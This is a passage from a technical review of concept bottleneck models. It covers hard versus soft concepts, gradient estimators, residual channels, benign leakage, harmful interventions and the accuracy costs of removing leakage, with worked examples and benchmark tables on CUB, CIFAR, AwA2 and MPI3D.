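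An independently trained class predictor would instead learn from the labels that when c1 is absent, y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first two averages would be 0.52 and 0.63, so the model would predict 1 for both, and accuracy would stay at 75%. Averaging is therefore much safer after independent training than after joint training.

### Training through a threshold

Hard concepts make joint training difficult because the threshold blocks the gradient. Moving a score from −3 to −2.9 leaves the hard value at 0, so the task loss doesn't change and the encoder learns nothing from that loss.

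The straight-through estimator, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2013, uses the hard value to compute the answer but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. Suppose the class predictor gives y = 1 the probability σ(6h), where h is the hard value of c1. On an input with c2 only, the score is −3, h is 0, and y = 1 gets a probability of one half. The straight-through gradient of the task loss with respect to the score is

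(0.5 − 1) × 6 × σ(−3)(1 − σ(−3)) = −0.14

and it pushes the score up, although the true gradient is zero. The concept loss pushes the score down with a strength of 0.05λ. At λ = 3 the concept loss is slightly stronger and the score stays low. At λ = 1 the score rises until it reaches the threshold, where the model starts to report c1 as present in order to get the answer right.

Joint training can thus still leak information through hard concepts, but doing so raises the concept loss more. With logits, a shift from −3 to −2.5 lowered the joint loss at any λ up to about 45. A hard value changes only if the score crosses zero, which raises the concept loss on those inputs from 0.05 to at least 0.69, an average increase of at least 0.16 over all the data. The task loss falls by at most 0.35, so the joint loss falls only for λ below about 2. The leakage is also visible in the concept accuracy,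 which is 75% instead of 100% if the hard value of c1 equals y.

**Gumbel-sigmoid sampling** is a second way to get a gradient. It replaces the threshold with a smooth function that training gradually makes steeper:

h = σ((s + g)/τ)

Here s is the concept's score, τ is a temperature, and g is random noise equal to ln(u/(1 − u)), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. (Subtracting one Gumbel-distributed number from another gives the same noise.) For example, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a score of 0.85. If the noise is −0.5, the sum is 0.35, and h is 0.67 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.97 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, h approaches 1 whenever s + g is positive, which happens with a probability of 0.7.

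Training can't start at a very low temperature because the gradient of h with respect to the score, h(1 − h)/τ, can nearly vanish. For this sample, it is 0.44 at a temperature of 0.5 and about a millionth at 0.02. Builders therefore start at a higher temperature and lower it during training. Until the temperature is very low, though, h is still graded and can carry more than one bit of information.

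*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* combines the two methods. It rounds each sample to 0 or 1 to compute the answer and uses the Gumbel-sigmoid only for the gradient, with a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.5. The class predictor therefore receives only 0s and 1s, even early in training.

Random sampling also hides small differences between probabilities. In the running example, a sample of c1 equals 1 with a probability of 5% or 27%, depending on c2. Once the true c1 is known, a single sample carries only 0.04 bits of information about c2, while the score carries half a bit. But a model that averages over many samples can recover the two probabilities, and therefore the full half bit.

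Havasi and colleagues used a third estimator, REINFORCE, to train a small number of unlabelled binary values. For each sample of these values, REINFORCE multiplies the probability assigned to the correct answer by the gradient of the sample's log-probability. Unlike the straight-through estimate, the result is correct on average, and they report that it works well when there are few values.

### Switches and codebooks

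A binary value can also switch each concept on or off. In such models, each concept has a graded score, such as its CLIP similarity to the image, and a binary Bernoulli variable. For each image, the network predicts the probability that this variable is 1. The class predictor receives the product of the score and the variable, so a concept that is switched off contributes nothing. A penalty during training keeps most concepts switched off.

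This shortens explanations but doesn't clean the remaining concepts. If c1 is switched on in the running example, the class predictor still receives −3 or −1. The pattern of switches also carries up to one extra bit per concept, and that bit can depend on anything in the image.

Some concepts need more than two values. A colour with eight possible values carries up to 3 bits of information. A hard CBM usually represents it with eight yes-or-no units, which allow 256 patterns, including "red and blue" and "no colour". Almudévar and colleagues trained a CBM this way on points from four intertwined spirals, with many more points from one spiral than from the others. The model predicted the most common class too often and often gave several classes a probability near 1 at once.

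A learned codebook avoids this by replacing a concept's vector with the nearest entry in a short list. The choice among K entries carries at most log₂ K bits, so a colour concept with eight entries carries at most 3 bits. In 2024 Wolfgang Stammer and colleagues proposed the Neural Concept Binder, which builds such lists without concept labels. It divides the representation of each object in an image into blocks, groups each block's values across the training images, and passes on only the nearest group's number for each block. People can look at the images in a group and merge or delete groups. Stammer and colleagues used the resulting codes to solve Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits.

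The size of an unlabelled codebook matters because spare entries can encode other information. Four entries for c1 would be enough to encode both c1 and c2, and the code would then be discrete but not clean.

### Restoring the links between concepts

A standard encoder predicts each concept separately. Havasi and colleagues give the example of "fur" and "scales", which exclude each other. If an encoder gives each a probability of 0.5, a hard CBM that averages over separate predictions puts 25% of the weight on an animal with both and 25% on an animal with neither, so half of the weight is on combinations that don't occur. A soft CBM can learn how to interpret a pair of 0.5s.

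**Autoregressive CBMs**, which Havasi and colleagues proposed as a remedy, predict the concepts in a fixed order, each from the input and all earlier concepts:

p(c | x) = p(c1 | x) · p(c2 | x, c1) · p(c3 | x, c1, c2) · …

Once the model has sampled "fur" as present, the predictor for "scales" receives that value and can output a probability near 0. The drawback is that the model has to compute the concepts one after another.

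Interventions are also harder, since a correction automatically affects only the later concepts. In the bird example, half of the birds have black wings, half have a black tail, and the two agree for 90% of birds. Suppose the model predicts the wings first, neither part is visible, and the user confirms a black tail. To update the wings, the model can draw many samples for them and weight each by the probability it gives to a black tail, which is 0.9 after "black wings" and 0.1 otherwise. The weighted share of black wings is then 90%, the correct probability given a black tail. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes Havasi and colleagues' procedure as this kind of importance-weighted sampling.

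Havasi and colleagues report that the design significantly improved concept accuracy and interventions, but later comparisons on CUB show almost no gain in concept accuracy. The gain in task accuracy over a hard CBM is about 2 points in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* and 12 points in the experiments of Galliamov and colleagues. Since task accuracy improves while concept accuracy barely changes, these results suggest that the design helps by getting whole combinations of concepts right.

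**Stochastic CBMs**, which Moritz Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed in 2024, model the links between all the concepts at once, so the concepts no longer have to be computed in sequence. The concept scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) and covariance matrix Σ, and the model then draws each concept as 0 or 1 from its score. It either learns one covariance matrix for all inputs or predicts one for each input.

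After a user corrects one concept, the exact probabilities of the others have no closed-form expression, so the model approximates them. It moves the corrected concept's score as far towards the user's value as a 99% confidence region allows, then shifts the other scores according to the covariance.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* criticises this step because it can change the predictions for other concepts too much. Suppose the scores for wings and tail both have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the user confirms black wings, the shortcut sets the wing score to 2.58. The tail score then has a mean of 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, and the probability of a black tail rises from 50% to 87%. Exact conditioning under the same model gives only 57%, because a bird can easily have black wings with a wing score near zero. The overshoot is largest for uncertain concepts, which a user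 would sensibly check first. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the stochastic model's accuracy fell after the first few corrections.

**Latent class CBMs** explain the links by a hidden category, such as "dark bird" or "light bird". The model predicts a probability πk(x) for each of K categories. Within a category, the concepts are independent, and concept j is present with probability

pkj(x) = σ(μj(x) + bkj)

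where μj(x) is the image's score for the concept and bkj is a learned adjustment for category k. Nobody labels the categories. Before training, a clustering algorithm groups the training images by their concept labels to provide a starting point.

With this structure, exact corrections take little computation. When a user supplies a concept's value, the model multiplies each category's probability by the probability of that value within the category, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the two categories, dark birds and light birds, are equally likely, and that black wings and a black tail each have a probability of 0.95 in dark birds and 0.05 in light ones. Confirming black wings raises the probability of "dark bird" from 0.5 to 0.95. The probability of a black tail becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

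The model again averages to get its prediction, computing the average exactly over the categories and estimating it within each category from ten samples of the concepts. An extra loss also trains the class predictor on the true concepts, because it will receive these once a user has corrected every concept. On CIFAR-10, this loss improved interventions by one to two points for each of the three kinds of model the paper tested with it.

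To compare the designs, the paper corrected the most uncertain remaining concept at each step and averaged task accuracy over all the steps:

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, separate concepts | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Stochastic CBM, one covariance matrix | 97.6% | 82.5% | 47.6% |
| Stochastic CBM, one matrix per input | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent class CBM | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

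The difference on CUB is larger after only a few corrections. After five, the latent class model was 96.9% accurate, the stochastic model 87.5% and the hard CBM 76.8%.

The voted labels probably inflate the CUB results. They allow at most 200 different lists of concepts, one per species, and the search for the best number of categories included 200. A category can then nearly match a single species, and a few corrections are enough to identify it. The trained model's categories didn't all match single species, since one grouped a crow, a cowbird and several blackbirds, all uniformly black. Still, the smaller gains on the CIFAR datasets better indicate how much the method helps when images of the same class have different concepts.

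The model also tolerates mistaken users. When 20% of the corrections on CUB were wrong and each model was told the error rate, the latent class model averaged 93.7%. No other model exceeded 84.0%, with or without that information. A wrong correction that conflicts with the others barely changes the category probabilities. With 70% of the training labels missing, however, the stochastic model had higher task accuracy on CUB than the latent class model (67.3% against 65.6%).

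The latent class model is also smaller and faster than a model that predicts a covariance matrix for each input. With 900 concepts, a latent class model with ten categories has 243,000 parameters in the concept layer, compared with 104 million for the covariance model. One round of corrections on 512 images took 3 milliseconds with the latent class model and 1.2 seconds with the covariance model.

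Adding the categories to concept embedding models also raised the intervention average on CUB, from 87.5% to 99.3%. The embedding model had been trained without random interventions, so including them in training might be a simpler way to get part of that gain. Better concept probabilities also don't remove any information hidden in the vectors.

### Are hard concepts clean?

Researchers disagree about this partly because they measure different things. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as the information about the answer that soft concepts contain beyond what hard ones do, so a hard model has no leakage by definition. Parisini and colleagues compared hard concepts with the true labels and found task and interconcept leakage scores (CTL and ICL) near zero. They tested only independently trained hard models, so the result doesn't show whether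 jointly trained ones leak.

Almudévar and colleagues looked at the scores before the threshold and calculated their uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) for unlabelled properties:

| Model | MPI3D, relevant to the task | MPI3D, irrelevant | Shapes3D, relevant | Shapes3D, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 28.1% | 7.4% | 18.1% | 20.6% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2% | 8.7% | 18.4% | 26.6% |
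| Stochastic CBM | 24.3% | 7.0% | 21.8% | 21.7% |

The hard models' scores contain about as much hidden information as those of the standard CBM. This is expected, because a threshold changes only what comes after it. In the running example, the scores are still −3 and −1 after a threshold is added.

However, the hidden information did not reach the class prediction. On MPI3D, the standard CBM was 99.9% accurate and both hard models were 24.2% accurate. A minimal CBM with the strongest penalty, which removed the information from the scores, was 24.9% accurate. The threshold leaves the information in the scores but keeps it from the class predictor. For a user who sees only "present" or "absent", either method is enough. If the interface shows probabilities, or if someone later trains a new class predictor on the scores, only the penalty helps.

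Joint training raises a different question, which is whether many bits together can encode the answer. A hard value that is always correct adds nothing to the true label, so hidden information has to take the form of errors. If a hard concept is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, it can hide at most

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. For an error rate of 3%, this is 0.19 bits. Over the 112 concepts of CUB it adds up to 22 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes only 7.6. A concept accuracy of 97% therefore doesn't rule out a hidden code for the species.

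This is an upper limit, and a linear class predictor couldn't read most such codes. In Galliamov and colleagues' experiments, training a hard CBM jointly instead of independently raised task accuracy on CUB by only 0.6 points, with the same concept accuracy, so the model seems to have used little of this capacity. The limit also helps explain why the results were so clear on MPI3D, where every model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy and so made no errors that could carry a code.

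Mahinpei and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that leakage may be a problem for any form of concept. In their experiment with random, meaningless concepts, even a modest number of hard ones captured more information about the digit images than one might expect. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise argues that hard concepts that are irrelevant to the task can pass on unintended information.

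But the true labels of those random concepts contain the same information, so there is no leakage in the sense of information beyond the labels. The experiment does show that several yes-or-no values can together reveal a good deal about an image even if none of them means anything, so thresholding can't fix a badly chosen list of concepts.

For a jointly trained model that averages over concept settings, the builder can round the concepts at test time and measure task accuracy again. In the example with averages of 0.43 and 0.56, rounding lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. In a real model, some of the drop may come from discarding genuine uncertainty about the concepts, so it helps to round an independently trained model in the same way and compare the two drops. If the joint model loses much more accuracy, its predictions probably depend on graded information that the reported zeros and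 ones leave out.

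## When the concepts cannot explain the task

Penalties and discretisation can't raise the 75% ceiling in the running example, where only c1 has labels. A builder who can't label more concepts has to accept that limit or let extra information reach the class predictor. The second option is easier to control if the extra information has its own place in the model, because then it doesn't have to be encoded in the concept values.

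### Residual channels

A hybrid CBM gives the class predictor some unlabelled activations r, called a residual channel, alongside the concept values, so the model becomes y = f(ĉ, r). The running example needs only one such activation. If r equals c2, a class predictor that outputs 1 whenever c1 + r is at least 1 is always right, and the value for c1 stays clean. If a user confirms that c1 is absent, r doesn't change, so the prediction stays correct.

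In the hybrid post-hoc CBM, the channel adds a residual's contribution to the score that the concepts produce, while *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives each class its own single residual value. Debot and Marra (2025) show in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that these designs and concept embedding models all fit one scheme, with a concept encoder, a residual encoder and a class predictor that receives the outputs of both.

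Ordinary training does not limit the residual to information the concepts lack. Suppose the residual r equals y instead of c2. The class predictor can then copy r and give c1 a weight of zero. Concept accuracy and task accuracy are still 100%, but the concepts no longer affect the answer.

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) gave a CUB model up to 64 residual activations in addition to all 112 voted concepts, which already determine the species. When they replaced each image's concept values with those of another image, task accuracy fell only from 79% to 75%. The same swap reduced accuracy from 75% to 2% in a CBM without a residual.

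### Keeping the residual separate from the concepts

Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways to stop the residual from repeating the concepts:

- **Decorrelation** penalises the squared covariance between concept values and residual activations. As printed, the formula skips every pair with the same index, such as the third concept and the third activation, although those pairs need the penalty as much as any other.
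- **Whitening** makes all the concept values and residual activations uncorrelated. It also decorrelates the concepts from each other, which distorts them if they are related.
- **Mutual information** minimisation trains a small extra network to predict the residual from the concepts. The penalty is the amount by which this network predicts an image's own residual better than a randomly chosen one, so it also covers relations that a correlation misses.

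The tests on CUB gave these task accuracies:

| Model | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM without residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Plain residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Decorrelation | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Correcting the concepts helps every model, so accuracy with true concepts hardly distinguishes them. Swapping in the concepts from another image shows a clearer difference. Whitening and the mutual information penalty both reach 96% accuracy with true concepts, but with the wrong concepts the whitened model still gets 60% of the species right, so it must be using species information from the residual.

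The mutual information penalty also did best on an incomplete set of concepts. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five, and Zabounidis and colleagues used the groups as concepts. Knowing only the true group allows 20% accuracy. With a residual, every model reached 60%. Supplying the true group raised the plain model to 72% and the penalised one to 83%. With another image's group, the plain model scored 59% and the penalised one 8%. The penalised residual seems to indicate mainly which of the five classes within a group is correct, which is useless without the group.

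Separation can reduce accuracy when the concept labels are poor. With CUB's original labels for each photograph, the mutual information penalty lowered accuracy from 76% to 73% because it pushed the class predictor to rely on noisy concepts.

A strict separation penalty can also lower accuracy when the class predictor is too simple for the task. In Debot and Marra's XOR example, a linear predictor can solve the task if one residual activation encodes "c1 without c2" and another encodes "c2 without c1". Both activations repeat information from the concepts, so the penalty removes them and accuracy falls back to 75%.

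### Limiting how much the model uses the residual

A residual can be independent of the concepts and still account for most of the model's answers, so a builder may want to limit its use directly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* drops the whole residual at random during training, so the class predictor has to learn to predict classes without it. The user can then switch the residual off and get an answer from the concepts alone.

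Debot and Marra base a measure on this switch. They compute each answer twice, once normally and once after averaging over residual values from the whole training set, so that the residual gives no information about the particular input. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree. They also add a term to the training loss that penalizes the difference between the two sets of class probabilities.

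Models trained for accuracy alone had low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts were complete and the class predictor was flexible enough to use them. With the penalty, models with a flexible predictor stayed accurate and stopped using the residual. Most models with a simple predictor could be accurate or independent of the residual, but not both.

On CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, the penalty only slightly reduced one linear model's accuracy in predicting whether a face is "young", from 84.94% to 84.75%. The largest weights moved from unnamed residual activations to concepts such as "gray hair".

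A builder should compare the SIS with the agreement that a constant answer would achieve. In the running example, a model with r = c2 agrees with its concepts-only version on 75% of inputs. A model that copies r = y and does not use c1 also scores 75%, because its concepts-only version always outputs 1, the more common class. The uncertainty in the score is also larger than Debot and Marra state. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs, they give an interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives 56% to 64%.

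### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that builders should aim for benign leakage instead of trying to remove all leakage. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Benign leakage supplies the missing information without interfering with corrections.

The definition splits each concept's representation into two parts. An intervention replaces the first part, c̄i, and leaves the second part, ri, alone. In a hybrid CBM, c̄i is the concept value and all concepts share one residual r. Leakage is benign under two conditions:

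- **Sufficiency:** I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The residual contains everything the input says about the answer beyond the true concepts.
- **Localisation:** I(y; c̄i | ri, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; ci | c₋ᵢ), where −i means all concepts except i. What concept i says about the answer is in the part that an intervention replaces.

In the running example, r = c2 supplies exactly the missing half bit, so it is sufficient. The shortcut r = y is also sufficient, but localisation is meant to rule it out. Once r gives the answer, the value for c1 adds 0 bits, while the true c1 carries 0.31 bits. The formula is only a rough test, because even with the ideal residual r = c2, the value for c1 adds 0.5 bits instead of 0.31. Knowing c2 increases the information that c1 gives about an OR.

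To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-intervention loss to the usual training losses:

L_int = average task loss after setting every concept to its true value

The proof that this produces sufficiency is short. With all concepts corrected, the class predictor receives c and r, and the lowest loss it can achieve is the remaining uncertainty,

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

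Training can't change H(y | c), so it can lower the total only by raising I(y; r | c), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that the class predictor is flexible enough and that an intervention replaces only the concept part. The loss requires one extra pass through the class predictor, which added about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

The loss does not enforce localisation, since r = y also brings it to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true concepts are already available, encoding them again in the residual is unnecessary.

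The CUB results of Zabounidis and colleagues are a reason not to rely on this hypothesis. They trained the class predictor on true concepts and let its errors adjust only the residual encoder, so the full-intervention loss was in effect the only task loss. Their model with a plain residual still had 75% accuracy when given another image's concepts. The concept set was complete, so the residual had nothing useful to add, and the hypothesis may hold better for incomplete sets.

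### The test on 22 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the loss on a version of CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM with 500 residual activations, and the clean one was an independently trained soft CBM. Both had linear class predictors.

| | Hybrid CBM with the loss | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUROC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

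The hybrid model also improved as a user corrected concepts, which it hadn't done without the loss. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all its concepts corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species to check whether the two models use concepts in the same way. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, although the hybrid model had 522 inputs. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point had 4.45 of the five in common. A hybrid model without the loss had 2.01 in common with the independent CBM.

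This shows that the loss makes the class predictor use the concepts, but not that the concepts account for its answers. Five hundred smaller weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and residual activations may also take much larger values than concepts, which lie between 0 and 1. For at least a quarter of the test images, the hybrid model is right and the independent model is wrong. Since their concepts are equally good, the residual is the likely reason. Swapping in another image's concepts would directly measure how much the answers depend on them, but the paper doesn't include that test.

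The residual also makes up for more than missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues used a flexible class predictor to measure an accuracy ceiling of 83.6% for 22 CUB concepts. The independent model scores 36 points lower, mostly because it predicts the concepts imperfectly or its linear predictor is too simple. Better concept predictions might therefore recover some of the accuracy without any leakage.

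In another experiment, without a concept loss, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 activations in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network and set them to the true concept labels when computing the full-intervention loss. Although these activations were not trained to predict the concepts, correcting them at test time improved the network's answers. They also came to resemble the concepts somewhat, with an average AUROC of 80.8%.

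The network still received the concept labels, because the loss inserts them. Its class predictor therefore learned what a 0 or 1 in each position means, which is enough for corrections to work. The experiment supports the claim that the loss encourages localisation. It also shows that a model can respond well to corrections even when its own concept values are poor.

Results on other datasets suggest that a separate channel works better than letting information leak into the concept values. With 9 of the 85 concepts in AwA2, jointly trained soft CBMs with the loss were initially more accurate than independent ones, but they became less accurate as concepts were corrected, because each correction overwrote leaked information. Hybrid models don't have that problem. On SUN, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75%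 of the residual activations during training to keep the channel from memorising the images.

*Position* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), the slides for the same argument, disputes the claims that leakage prevents useful corrections and makes models less interpretable, but not the claim that it creates safety risks. On interpretability, the paper adds that a clean model with incomplete concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. This conflates explaining the correct label with explaining the model's answer. If the deciding concept is missing, a clean hard CBM can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but its concepts still fully determine its answer, even when that answer is wrong, whereas a hybrid model's concepts don't.

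### When a correction makes the answer worse

Verghese and colleagues later showed that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. They define the harm of an intervention as the average task loss after it minus the average before it.

The proof constructs an example in which a labelled concept c and an unlabelled concept u are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is y = c + 10u. The encoder gets c wrong 1% of the time. The residual stores whether u differs from the predicted c, rather than u itself. The class predictor recovers u by combining the residual with the predicted c.

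Suppose c = 1 and u = 0, but the encoder predicts c = 0. The residual records "no difference", so the class predictor infers u = 0 and outputs 0. The right answer is 1, so the squared error is 1. If the user corrects c to 1, the residual still records "no difference", so the class predictor infers u = 1 and outputs 11, which raises the squared error to 100. Averaged over all inputs, the correction raises the squared error from 0.01 to 1. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make this increase arbitrarily large. Yet localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits.

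The result is narrower than "arbitrarily harmful" suggests. The model is wrong on the same 1% of inputs before and after the correction, and only the size of its errors grows. The example also isn't evidence against the full-intervention loss, because a residual that stored u directly would bring that loss to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the conditions alone can't ensure useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the class predictor.

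The distinction between full and partial correction matters more in practice. The full-intervention loss trains the model for the case where every concept is correct, but a user with 50 concepts on the screen will check only a few. Correcting only some of the concepts can turn a right answer wrong, even in a clean hard CBM. On the XOR task, suppose the true concepts are (0, 1) and the encoder predicts (1, 0). The model still gives the right answer, 1, because the two errors cancel out. Correcting only c1 gives (0, 0) and the wrong answer, and correcting c2 as well makes the answer right again.

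Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises every step that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, task loss after correcting one more concept − task loss before)

There are too many possible correction steps to check them all, so training samples five per batch. Each sample consists of a random set of already corrected concepts and one more to correct. The gradient of this loss updates only the residual encoder and the class predictor. It doesn't reach the predicted concepts, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by predicting them differently.

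Synthetic data with five labelled concepts made it possible to test every order of correction. Without the full-intervention loss or the monotonic loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The full-intervention loss removed the harm after all five concepts were corrected, but not the harm after only some were. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Harm after full correction was greater when the answer depended more on unlabelled concepts.

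The CUB experiment used 80 different sets of 50 concepts drawn from the original labels for each photograph. Three hybrid models were trained on each set, and each model was tested with 512 random orders of correction.

| Training | Harm after correcting all 50 | Largest partial harm | Orders with a harmful state | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| Full-intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
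| Both losses | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

The squared error of the concept predictions was 0.141 with neither loss, 0.156 with the full-intervention loss and 0.146 with both, so the safer corrections came with slightly less accurate concept predictions.

The monotonic loss works as designed, but the harm was small to begin with. A rise of 0.0054 in the log loss means the probability of the right species falls by about half a percent of its value. The count of harmful orders includes any average rise above 0.00000001, so the 91.2% figure makes the harm look worse than it is. However, an average over the test set can hide serious harm to predictions for individual images.

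The benefit of corrections was just as small. With the full-intervention loss, supplying the true value of all 50 concepts improved the log loss by only 0.0019. These models seem to predict the class almost entirely from the residual, perhaps because CUB's original labels are so noisy. A class predictor that ignored the concepts would have no harmful steps and a monotonic loss of zero. Low harm is therefore reassuring only if corrections also help noticeably, or if swapping the concepts lowers accuracy.

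Users also don't choose concepts at random, and some sampled steps create combinations of concepts that never occur in real inputs. Verghese and colleagues name both as limitations.

### High-risk uses

Parisini and colleagues take the opposite view for medicine and other high-risk fields. They accept that a residual channel can in principle preserve the meaning of the labelled concepts, but warn that a model may rely on the channel so heavily that the model is equivalent to a network without concepts. They add that nobody has a general method for interpreting the unlabelled part and including it safely.

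A residual channel would solve part of the problem in the cancer treatment example. If the residual encodes whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the tumour grade no longer changes that information by accident. But the doctor still can't see that the model has inferred a spread, or check whether the inference is right. The full-intervention and monotonic losses don't make the inference visible, because they only affect what happens after a correction.

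Neither side has tested its main claim about people. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments show that a leaky model can be accurate and correctable, but they don't involve users who read its explanations. Parisini and colleagues show that incomplete concept sets increase leakage and that good intervention results can hide it. Their measurements cover ordinary CBMs and concept embedding models, not hybrid CBMs, and the cancer case is a thought experiment. The evidence therefore doesn't show how often a residual leads to a bad decision.

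A hybrid CBM with a small residual, a mutual information penalty and the full-intervention loss is a reasonable design if users mainly correct concepts to get better answers. If they have to use the concepts to justify a decision, hard concepts are safer, despite their lower accuracy.

A builder who needs both can show two answers, one from the full model and one with the residual switched off. In the running example with r = c2, the answers always agree when c1 is present and differ on half of the inputs when c1 is absent. When they differ, the user knows that the listed concept doesn't account for the full model's answer.

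## What clean concepts cost in accuracy

Models with clean concepts are often less accurate than a black box, a network trained only to predict the answer. Published accuracy losses from cleaning the concepts range from less than one percentage point to 75 points. Much of this range comes from combining three sources of loss: an incomplete concept set, the removal of leakage, and a class predictor allowed to use only a few concepts.

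### Three costs in the running example

In the OR example, each cost can take the same 25 points:

| Labelled concepts | Concept values | Concepts the class predictor may use | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | leaky | c1 | 100% |
| c1 | clean | c1 | 75% |
| c1, c2 | clean | both | 100% |
| c1, c2 | clean | only one | 75% |

When only c1 has labels, accuracy drops by 25 points after its values are cleaned. The drop comes from the missing concept, c2, whose absence leakage had hidden. Once c2 has labels too, using clean values doesn't lower accuracy. If both concepts have labels but the predictor may use only one, that restriction causes the loss.

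In a real model, the accuracy lost to an incomplete concept set is the black box's accuracy minus the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts. The accuracy lost by removing leakage is the difference between the same design's accuracy before and after cleaning. To measure the loss from sparsity, the builder trains two class predictors on the same concept values, one unrestricted and one sparse, and compares their accuracy.

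Saralajew and colleagues use a related breakdown in their audit of CUB. They train one linear classifier on a model's continuous concept scores and another on the same scores after discretisation. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus that of the classifier on continuous scores, and a positive gap suggests that information reaches the answer without passing through the concepts. The encoding gap is the difference in accuracy between the two classifiers. In the running example, the leaky encoder has an encoding gap of 25 points and no bypass gap. For a clean encoder with c2 in a residual channel, these values are swapped. In real models, the encoding gap also includes legitimate uncertainty about the concepts, which discretisation discards along with the leakage.

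### The cost of removing leakage

Three papers allow a comparison within the same experiment:

| Source | Dataset | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almudévar and colleagues | MPI3D | strictest penalty | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Almudévar and colleagues | CUB | strictest penalty | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | CUB | soft to hard, joint training | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | AwA2 | soft to hard, joint training | 87.6% | 85.3% |
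| *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* | CUB | soft to hard | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* | CIFAR-10 | soft to hard | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* | CIFAR-100 | soft to hard | 39.3% | 38.0% |

Accuracy on MPI3D drops by 75 points because the concept set is incomplete. The labelled concepts contain little information about the answer, so nearly all of the standard model's accuracy came from leaked information. A milder penalty would recover accuracy only by allowing more leakage.

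That explanation doesn't work for CUB, where the voted concepts determine the species. The 4-point loss probably comes from the encoder's mistakes. Leaked information about the species can compensate for a wrong concept, and graded scores indicate to the class predictor which concepts are uncertain. The penalty removes some of the leaked information and some of the information about uncertainty.

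Switching from soft to hard concepts lowered accuracy on CUB by 5.8 points in one paper and 0.3 in another. The drop may be smaller in the second paper because its hard model averages its answer over possible concept settings, which preserves the encoder's uncertainty and possibly some leakage. That paper's own latent class model, which links the concepts through hidden categories, does better than the soft CBM with binary concepts, reaching 72.4% on CUB, 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and 40.0% on CIFAR-100.

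### Penalties that raise accuracy

Galliamov and colleagues report that their penalty on information about the input usually improves accuracy. These are their results for four designs, with a black box for comparison:

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |
| Soft joint CBM | 70.8% | 87.6% | 79.7% |
| with bound-based penalty | 72.7% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
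| with estimator-based penalty | 72.6% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Hard joint CBM | 65.0% | 85.3% | – |
| with bound-based penalty | 65.4% | 84.5% | – |
| with estimator-based penalty | 65.5% | 85.6% | – |
| Hard independent CBM | 64.4% | 83.6% | – |
| with bound-based penalty | 68.9% | 82.3% | – |
| with estimator-based penalty | 69.1% | 83.4% | – |
| Soft independent CBM | 63.9% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| with bound-based penalty | 64.3% | 84.7% | 84.5% |
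| with estimator-based penalty | 64.6% | 85.3% | 84.8% |

On CUB, both versions of the penalty improved all seven designs that Galliamov and colleagues tested. On AwA2, half of the 14 penalised models were less accurate than their originals, by up to 1.3 points.

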